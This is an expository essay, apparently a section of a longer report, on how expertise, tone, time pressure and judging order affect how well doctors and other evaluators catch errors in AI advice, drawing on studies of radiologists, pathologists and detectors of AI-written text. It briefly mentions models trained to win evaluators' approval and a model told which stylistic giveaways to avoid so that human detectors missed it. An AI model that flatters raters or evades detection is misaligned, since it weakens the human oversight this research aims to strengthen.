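In the early 1970s, an actor posing as Dr Fox lectured groups of professionals on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", a subject he knew nothing about. Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly, who published the experiment in 1973, had given him an impressive invented biography. According to Armstrong (1980), he spent an hour on double talk, contradictions and irrelevant jokes, then 30 minutes on discussion. A forum post, *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*, lists three audiences: 11 people at a teacher training conference, 11 mental health educators, and 33 educators and administrators on a graduate course. None of the 55 realised that the lecture was nonsense. Walker writes that over 90% said it had stimulated their thinking, though nobody asked whether they had understood it.

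The audiences knew a lot about education or mental health and presumably little about game theory. Their professional standing evidently didn't help them notice that the lecture was empty. But the experiment had no control condition. No audience heard the same nonsense from a dull speaker or a sound lecture from a lively one, and no game theorists took part. The audiences might have been as polite about any visiting speaker, so we can't tell how much of their praise was due to Fox's manner.

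A later experiment, described in Discover's *Boys and girls, please open your textbooks to page 69*, added some of the missing comparisons. In it, 207 students watched lectures that varied in both content and "seduction", or liveliness. Their ratings reflected how much content a lecture had only when the lecture was dull. Students who saw lively lectures also did better on a 26-item test, so those lectures may have deserved some of their higher ratings.

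Peer and Babad (2014) repeated the original experiment with the original video in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*. Kurtz (2014) reports in *Reevaluating 'Dr. Fox Effect,' Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson* that they found students could enjoy the lecture without believing they had learned anything from it. The 1973 audiences might have said the same if asked. People judging an AI answer outside their field may likewise call it excellent but admit, when asked directly, that they couldn't check it.

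### Radiologists and other doctors reading X-rays

Doctors often have to judge advice that is close to their own field but outside it. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) studied this with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. These physicians often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them than radiologists do. Each doctor saw eight X-rays with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the study labelled it as coming from an AI system in half of the design and from an experienced radiologist in the other half. It described both sources as having a record on a par with experts.

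The doctors rated the quality of the advice on a seven-point scale. Radiologists rated wrong advice about 1.0 point lower than correct advice, while the other physicians rated it only about 0.4 points lower. The radiologists also rated advice about half a point lower when they thought an AI system had produced it. The other physicians rated such advice 0.22 points lower, which was not a significant difference. The difference between the two groups' reactions to the label could also be due to chance.

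However, the radiologists' lower opinion of the AI did not make them less likely to follow it. The label had no significant effect on either group's diagnoses, and accuracy was lower with wrong advice than with correct advice by about 40 percentage points for radiologists and 38 for the others.

Skill differed greatly despite those similar losses. Gaube and colleagues counted a doctor as correct if she rejected a wrong suggestion, even if her own diagnosis was also wrong. This avoids the problem in Xu and colleagues' skin-image study, where physicians could switch from one wrong answer to another without losing accuracy. The published figures imply these rates.

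| Group | Accepted correct advice | Accepted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 90% | 50% |
| Internal and emergency physicians | 75% | 62% |

The radiologists were much better at telling good advice from bad. Their acceptance rate fell by about 40 points when the advice was wrong, compared with 13 points for the other physicians. The other physicians also turned down more of the correct advice, so they had less basis for judging advice and were not simply more gullible. More years in practice went with higher accuracy among the radiologists (p = .003) but not among the others, as we would expect if experience helps mainly in the field where a doctor gained it.

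Even so, the radiologists accepted half the wrong suggestions. Gaube and colleagues varied the stated source of the advice but not its tone, so their results concern the ability to check advice and the influence of a label, not the effect of warmth.

The title of a later experiment gives its main result: *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. The result is encouraging for hospitals whose AI is usually right, but it doesn't show that these physicians could recognise wrong advice.

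### Knowing where one's field ends

An evaluator who knows she lacks the expertise to judge an answer can look things up or decline to judge. But her credentials may make her feel able to judge when she isn't. Psychologists have studied a version of this called overclaiming, in which people claim to know about things that don't exist.

Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) asked people how well they knew various terms, some of them invented, in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*. In the finance experiment, 100 participants saw 15 terms, three of which were made up (Medical Xpress, 2015). The more people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know the invented terms, whatever their actual knowledge. Warning people that some terms were fictitious did not weaken this relationship. When the researchers made people feel more expert in geography, they claimed to know more nonexistent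 places, so feeling expert seems to cause overclaiming.

Experts are not necessarily more prone to the error, because people who feel expert are not always experts. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, combined 17 of their own studies and compared experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology. The more people knew about a topic, the less they overclaimed. Knowledge helped most among those who felt most expert, though the researchers call the protection modest. However, KevinMD's *Trust me, I'm an expert* (2024) recounts research in which experts at first seemed better at judging their own accuracy, but lost that advantage once the researchers accounted for how hard the questions were.

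Knowledge therefore protects evaluators, while feeling knowledgeable makes them easier to mislead. A doctor has plenty of both in her own specialty. In a neighbouring specialty, she may lack most of the knowledge but keep much of the feeling, because the vocabulary is familiar and people still call her "doctor". In a remote field she probably has neither. The 2015 experiments are consistent with this, since feeling expert in biology was associated specifically with overclaiming about biology. A cardiologist may be more easily misled by a wrong answer about skin disease than by one about employment law, where she knows she is a layperson.

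None of these experiments involved AI advice. But an invented drug trial in a chatbot's answer resembles an invented term on a questionnaire, and an evaluator who thinks she remembers the trial has no reason to look it up. A laboratory experiment on personal finance also provides some evidence about advice in general. Sprenger's *Financial Literacy* found that financially literate people sought less advice but were no less likely to follow it when they got it, even when it was only of moderate quality.

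*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) gives a philosophical account of the same danger. Ballantyne defines an expert as someone who has enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Epistemic trespassers are experts who pass judgment in a field where they lack the evidence, the skill, or both. His best-known example is Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who insisted, against the medical evidence, that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer.

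Pauling's mistake was obvious, but Ballantyne thinks most trespassing is harder to notice because many questions belong to several fields. For example, whether a patient with heart failure is fit to drive a lorry is partly a medical question and partly a legal one. A cardiologist checking an AI's answer may correctly approve the medical part, then approve the legal part without noticing that it is outside their field.

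Ballantyne doubts that experts can rely on their critical thinking outside their own field, because research on learning often finds that people fail to transfer a skill to an unfamiliar setting. Advice such as "consider alternative explanations" is little use to someone who doesn't know what the alternatives are. An outsider also has no record of past judgments in the new field, so she can't tell whether she is any good at it.

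Samuel Wineburg gave professional historians and high school students conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington. Specialists in American history did best, but historians of other places and periods also outperformed the students. The historians examined who had written each document and why, while the students relied on their own experience. Judging a witness's motives is similar to what an evaluator must do to discount an earnest tone, so this skill may carry over between related fields. The historians were also older and better educated than the students, which could explain some of their advantage.

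Ballantyne objects to experts holding confident opinions about questions in other fields, but not to their investigating those questions. An evaluator could therefore avoid trespassing by writing "I can't judge this", though many rating tasks make that difficult by requiring a score. Her employer may be better placed than she is to notice that she is trespassing, since it can compare her qualifications with the question. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) makes a similar point about courts, where judges and jurors can often recognise a trespassing witness from their credentials and track record.

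### A cardiologist reads about drugs and deposits

Suppose a cardiologist is reviewing two AI answers for approval. Both begin, "What a thoughtful question! It's wonderful that you want to get this right." The first says a patient should wait 12 hours after the last dose of an ACE inhibitor, a common blood pressure drug, before starting sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure. The correct interval is 36 hours, because the combination can cause dangerous swelling of the face and throat. The second says a landlord in England has 90 days to put a tenant's deposit in a protection scheme. The correct limit is 30 days.

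| Check | Heart medication | Tenancy law |
|---|---|---|
| Remember the right figure | Yes | No |
| Work out whether the figure makes sense | Yes, she knows why the drugs are dangerous together | No, a legal deadline could be almost any length |
| Notice what the answer leaves out | Yes, such as the patient's kidney function | Unlikely, she may not know that the rules differ for lodgers |
| Look it up | Yes, and she knows which sources to trust | Yes, if she finds current guidance for the right country |
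| Ask a specialist | A pharmacist | A housing adviser |
| Reread the answer without the greeting | Yes | Yes |

On the drug question, she can do the first three checks in her head, and she may notice the wrong number before she has decided to check anything. On the tenancy question, she has to suspect a problem and then take the time to search. The search is easy, and a careful lay rater could do it just as well. Her medical training might make her more likely to search if it taught her to verify doses, or less likely if she is used to recognising errors on sight.

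Resisting tone doesn't enable the evaluator to detect mistakes outside her field. Rereading the tenancy answer without its greeting would remove the warmth, but she still wouldn't know whether "90 days" was right. She could discount tone perfectly, giving the warm and neutral versions the same accuracy score, and still approve the error in both.

A housing lawyer would be in the opposite position, able to correct the deposit deadline at once but not the drug interval. Researchers could have both professions rate both answers in warm and neutral wording, so that each serves as the other's lay group. If knowledge of the subject protects people, tone should affect each profession less in its own field. If professional training teaches people to be wary of manner in general, tone should affect both professions less than it affects other people, even in the unfamiliar field.

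### Is familiarity with AI text a separate expertise?

Someone who reads a lot of chatbot prose might recognise that greeting as a formula without knowing medicine or law. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) show in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* that this familiarity can be a real skill. They hired nine freelancers to decide whether a person or an AI model had written each of a set of English non-fiction articles. Each AI article had the same title and subtitle as a human one.

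Four of the freelancers did not use language models for writing. On the first 60 articles, they caught 56.7% of the AI texts but also wrongly flagged about half of the human ones. This was little better than chance, though they felt confident. The other five often used language models for tasks such as editing and copywriting. They caught 92.7% of the AI texts and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human ones. Over 300 articles, some of which the researchers had paraphrased or "humanized" to avoid detection, the majority vote of these five was wrong once. The researchers had given them no training or feedback.

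The articles required no specialist knowledge, so this skill is separate from domain expertise. The frequent users noticed overused words such as "crucial" and "testament", predictable sentence patterns, quotations that all sounded alike, and vaguely optimistic endings. The group of frequent users is small and the models date from 2024, but the gap between the two groups is too large to dismiss.

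Recognising a style is different from discounting it. A frequent user might recognise "What a thoughtful question!" as typical of AI and still believe the 90-day figure. The frequent users had to identify who wrote an article, whereas an evaluator of AI output usually knows that already and has to judge whether the output is correct. Russell and colleagues did not investigate factual accuracy, which did not seem to be an important clue for their participants. The programmers in Kabir and colleagues' experiment usually recognised ChatGPT's answers but still missed many of its errors.

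She might also overcorrect and let a warm tone count against an answer. If she has learned to associate gushing prose with unreliable systems, she may mark down a warm answer that gives the right deadline.

One of the five frequent users also shows how much this skill can depend on particular habits of style. This person caught at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three rounds, but only 16.7% after the researchers switched to o1-Pro, an OpenAI model that used more contractions and slang. In the last round, after the researchers had told the model which giveaways to avoid, they caught none. Most of their explanations in those two rounds mentioned the formality of the writing, and they took a casual style as a sign of a human author.

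## Do fatigue, time pressure and the order of judging weaken protection?

A housing lawyer who knows that a landlord has 30 days to protect a deposit can correct an answer that says 90, but only if she reads the sentence carefully. Whether she does may depend on her working conditions. Studies often do not separate four of these conditions.

Fatigue comes from working too long or sleeping too little, while time pressure means having too little time for each item. Either can occur without the other. Workload is the amount of work someone has to do, or the number of tasks competing for her attention. Loss of vigilance is a decline in noticing rare events during a long period of monitoring, and monotonous work can cause it even when the workload is light. The remedies also differ, since a break helps a tired evaluator but leaves a rushed one with even less time.

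Both persuasion models predict that experts who lack the time or energy to check an answer will rely more on cues such as tone. But hurry may affect lay raters too. Protection is the difference between tone's effects on the two groups, so it weakens only if the effect grows more for experts than for lay raters. In these invented figures, experts become more susceptible to tone in both hurried cases but lose protection in only one.

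| Condition | Tone effect, lay raters | Tone effect, experts | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Hurried, experts affected more | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Hurried, both affected equally | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

To tell these cases apart, an experimenter needs experts and lay people to rate both warm and neutral wording, with and without time pressure. That gives eight averages to compare, instead of the four needed to measure protection alone. To estimate the effect of time pressure on protection with the same precision as protection itself, the experimenter would need about four times as many ratings in total.

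The prediction could also be wrong. A hurried cardiologist might skip the compliment and go straight to the dose, in which case time pressure would reduce the effect of warmth.

### Pathologists with ten seconds to answer

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested how time pressure affects 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in an image of stained tissue. Pathologists make such estimates routinely, because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour DNA.

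Each expert judged 20 images alone and then, after a two-week break, judged them again with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing.

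| Judgments made with AI | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Average error in all cases | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Reliance on the AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Wrong advice overturned about 7% of correct judgments both with and without the countdown. The study was small, so the true rates could differ by about four percentage points in either direction, if we treat the judgments as independent. Still, the result does not support the idea that time pressure makes experts abandon more correct answers.

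The 7% also understates how readily these experts deferred. Rosbach and colleagues divided the 38 overturned judgments by all 560, including those where the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. The 7% therefore can't be compared with the 35% of right answers that physicians gave up in the dermatology experiment with cited passages. By the 25% standard, the AI's advice did slightly more harm than good, overturning 38 correct judgments and correcting 29 wrong ones. It still made the estimates more accurate on average, which is possible because an estimate can move closer to the truth without crossing 25%.

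The researchers conclude that time pressure made the overturned judgments worse, as the second row of the table suggests. They didn't test this difference statistically, and chance could easily produce it, since it is only about 1.35 standard errors from zero if the cases are independent.

The rise in reliance has stronger statistical support (p = .017), but its meaning is less clear. Reliance here is the distance between an expert's first and second estimates, divided by the sum of that distance and the distance between her second estimate and the AI's. If she said 40% alone, the AI said 60% and she then said 50%, her reliance is 0.5.

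But people rarely give the same estimate twice. If she ignored the AI and happened to say 45% the second time, the measure would still give 0.25. Hasty estimates vary more, so a countdown could raise the measured reliance even if nobody paid more attention to the AI. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how much of the movement came from people's estimates varying on their own.

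It may also be sensible for experts to rely on the AI more when rushed, if time pressure makes their own estimates less reliable and the AI's advice is reasonably good. Working alone, the experts had an average error of 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. That difference was barely significant in a one-tailed test (p = .045), and across both rounds the countdown had no significant effect on accuracy (p = .19).

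Experience had a clearer association with reliance. The researchers grouped the experts into four brackets, from under five years of practice to over 15, and reliance was 0.06 lower with each step up (p < .001), about as much as the countdown raised it. But only two of the 28 experts had under five years of experience, and lower reliance includes ignoring good advice as well as bad.

The analysis of experience didn't include the countdown, so we don't know whether the most experienced pathologists remained independent when rushed. Comparing their judgments with and without the countdown would most directly test whether time pressure weakens the protection that expertise gives.

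Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less (p = .050), while those who felt more confident when using the AI relied on it more (p < .001). The second group may have followed the AI because its presence reassured them, or they may have felt confident because their estimates ended up close to the AI's.

Earlier research on time pressure is also mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite work by Rice and colleagues (2008), in which people relied more on automation when time was short, and by Rieger and Manzey (2022), in which they relied on it less. The effect may depend on how long the advice takes to use. People can adopt a single percentage faster than they can check it, but a hurried reader may not finish a long chatbot answer.

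### Longer queues and rarer errors

Rosbach and colleagues created time pressure with a countdown on each image, but they point out that pathologists' deadlines usually come from the volume of specimens, and that sleep and emotional state also affect daily stress. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about workload and none about fatigue. Wen and colleagues, who trained models to win evaluators' approval, gave everyone on the same task the same time limit, so their results can't show the effect of time pressure.

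The effect of workload on reviewers is hard to measure from the records organisations usually keep. In an invented example, programmers at a company start using AI and submit 200 changes a week instead of 100. Reviewers still approve 90% of them, and the company still has to reverse 2% of the approved changes later. The approval rate might have held steady because reviewers have stopped reading carefully, or because the changes are smaller, more people are reviewing them, or the code is as good as before.

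The steady reversal rate doesn't prove that reviewing is as careful as ever, because a company reverses only the faults it notices, and some take months to appear. Even if reviewing is as careful, twice as many faulty changes now get through. To find out whether reviewers have become easier to fool, the company would need to plant known errors and compare how many the reviewers catch in busy and quiet weeks. To find out whether tone is the cause, it would also need to vary the wording of the explanations that accompany the code.

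Loss of vigilance could become a greater problem as AI systems improve. If 2% of answers are wrong, an evaluator who approves everything is right 98% of the time and gets little feedback that she has stopped checking. Experiments usually include far more errors, so they may underestimate the share of errors an expert would miss at the end of a long day. The primary care physicians who reviewed draft messages to patients missed most of the flawed ones even in a short session with frequent errors.

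None of this evidence shows that tired or overloaded experts give more weight to a warm or confident tone. That claim is an inference from the persuasion models. The pathologists' AI gave numbers and images, not friendly prose, so even a clear effect of the countdown would have shown deference to the AI's content rather than its tone.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

The order of judging can matter even when an evaluator is rested and has plenty of time. An evaluator who sees the AI's answer first may interpret the case based on that answer, a tendency called anchoring. Reaching a conclusion beforehand gives the evaluator something to compare the answer with.

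In the skin-image experiment, Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants either to judge each image alone first or to see the AI's answer first. Those who saw the answer first then reconsidered with it hidden. According to the paper's abstract, seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes for both lay people and physicians when the AI was wrong. According to Columbia DBMI's article, clinicians who saw the AI first were "noticeably more likely to defer to it".

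The detailed results are less definite. By the end, lay people who had judged alone first were 0.5 percentage points more accurate than those who had seen the AI first (confidence interval −1.7 to 2.6). Physicians who had judged alone first were 2.0 points less accurate (−9.1 to 5.0). Neither difference was significant, but these figures cover all the images, and the AI was right about most of them, so harm from wrong advice could easily go unnoticed. A six-point fall in accuracy on the two images with wrong advice would lower a lay person's overall accuracy by only one point.

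The share of "deferential" participants, who answered correctly only when the AI was right, is more informative. Differences in skill confounded this measure in the comparison between physicians and students, but random assignment largely removes that problem here, since the groups who saw the AI first and second should have been about equally skilled.

Among lay people, the deferential share was 7 to 10 percentage points higher when they saw the AI first, for each of the four kinds of support. None of these differences was significant alone (p = .067 to .170), but each comparison involved only about a quarter of the participants. Averaging the four as independent estimates gives a difference of about 9 points, roughly three standard errors from zero. This calculation is approximate because some figures in the paper's supplementary table don't agree with one another.

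Among physicians, the share rose by 12 points with verbal explanations (p = .150) and hardly changed with the bare prediction. The average rise across the four kinds of support was about 8 points, 1.7 standard errors from zero. Seeing the AI first probably made lay people more deferential and may have done the same to physicians. The increases for the two groups are nearly equal, so there is no sign that this order reduces experts' advantage, although the margin of error on the difference is about 10 points either way.

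When participants who had seen the AI's advice first reconsidered without it, their average accuracy changed little (0.2 points among lay people and 2.3 among physicians, neither significant). Reconsidering without the advice apparently doesn't replace making an independent judgment before seeing it.

### Veterinary radiologists and the red triangle

An older experiment, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), tested specialists on more familiar work. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's results along with the image. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the AI's results.

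The AI gave every finding a likelihood, and a red triangle marked those at 60% or above. The triangle added little information beyond the number beside it, so it was something like a confidence cue. The researchers compared findings just below and just above 60%.

| Group | Reported findings rated 55–59% by the AI | Reported findings rated 60–65% by the AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI first | 20% | 48% | 28 points |
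| Judged alone first | 25% | 40% | 15 points |

The specialists who judged alone first hardly ever changed their minds, so the triangles can't explain most of their 15-point difference, which probably came from what they saw in the X-rays. The additional 13 points in the other group are a reasonable estimate of how much the triangle influenced specialists who saw it from the start. This result is one of the better signs that presentation can sway experts in their own field, though a warning symbol is very different from a friendly tone, and the experiment had no lay group.

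High stakes may have offered some protection. When the AI marked a finding that was not critical, 76% of those who saw the AI first reported it, compared with 65% of those who judged alone. For critical findings, which need immediate care, the figures were 67% and 65%. This fits the prediction that motivation makes people examine content more carefully. But Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing their main results, and each percentage has a standard error of three or four points.

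Studies of lay people have given inconsistent results on whether judging before seeing the AI's advice helps. Fogliato and colleagues cite one study in which judging first reduced reliance on wrong advice, another in which it slightly improved predictions, and a third that detected no effect.

### What an independent first judgment costs

Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's answer is the best-supported way to preserve an expert's independence, but it makes the expert less responsive to both good and bad advice. The veterinary radiologists who recorded their own judgments first later revised 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, about 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with the AI. The AI was 94% accurate and the radiologists were 90% accurate, so they probably rejected many useful corrections. They also found the AI less useful than the other group did.

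On findings where radiologists usually agree, the group that judged alone first was right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the other group. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. Both differences are imprecise estimates. Because the AI was usually right, the small loss on its correct answers cancelled the gain on its wrong ones.

People don't always stick to their first judgment. The primary care physicians who first judged skin images alone improved greatly after seeing the AI's answers, perhaps because they knew how uncertain their own diagnoses were. The pathologists gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own earlier one, but few probably remembered theirs after two weeks. A recorded judgment probably protects an evaluator most when it is recent and visible and she has reason to trust it.

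Whether the practice is worthwhile therefore depends on whether the expert or the AI is more accurate. Suppose it cuts the share of AI answers an expert copies blindly from 60% to 30%. If she is right 90% of the time alone and the AI is right 80% of the time, her accuracy rises by three percentage points. If she is right 70% of the time and the AI 90%, it falls by six. An employer might still accept that loss if the AI's rare errors are much more dangerous than the expert's.

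Judging before seeing the AI's output also takes time. The veterinary radiologists spent about three minutes per image in either order, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true difference could be more than a minute. Their task was unusually suited to the practice, since the form already had "no" filled in for every finding. A doctor can't write her own version of every letter before reading the AI's draft, because the draft would then save her no time.

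She could instead note a few essentials before opening the draft, such as the right dose and the symptoms that should send the patient to hospital. The draft's tone can't influence what she has already written. But her notes won't help her catch an error she didn't think to cover. She is also likely to skip writing them under a heavy workload, so the method needs protected time.

According to Zewe, it might work better to require users to give a hypothesis first and then have the AI suggest other conditions to consider. Users would then have less of a verdict to defer to, but ruling out the extra suggestions takes time, and a list of options brought no clear benefit in the sepsis experiment.

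To limit the effect of warmth, an organisation could remove compliments and reassurance from an answer before an expert checks its facts, so that a tired expert doesn't have to make an effort to discount them. Someone would then have to review the full version separately for tone.
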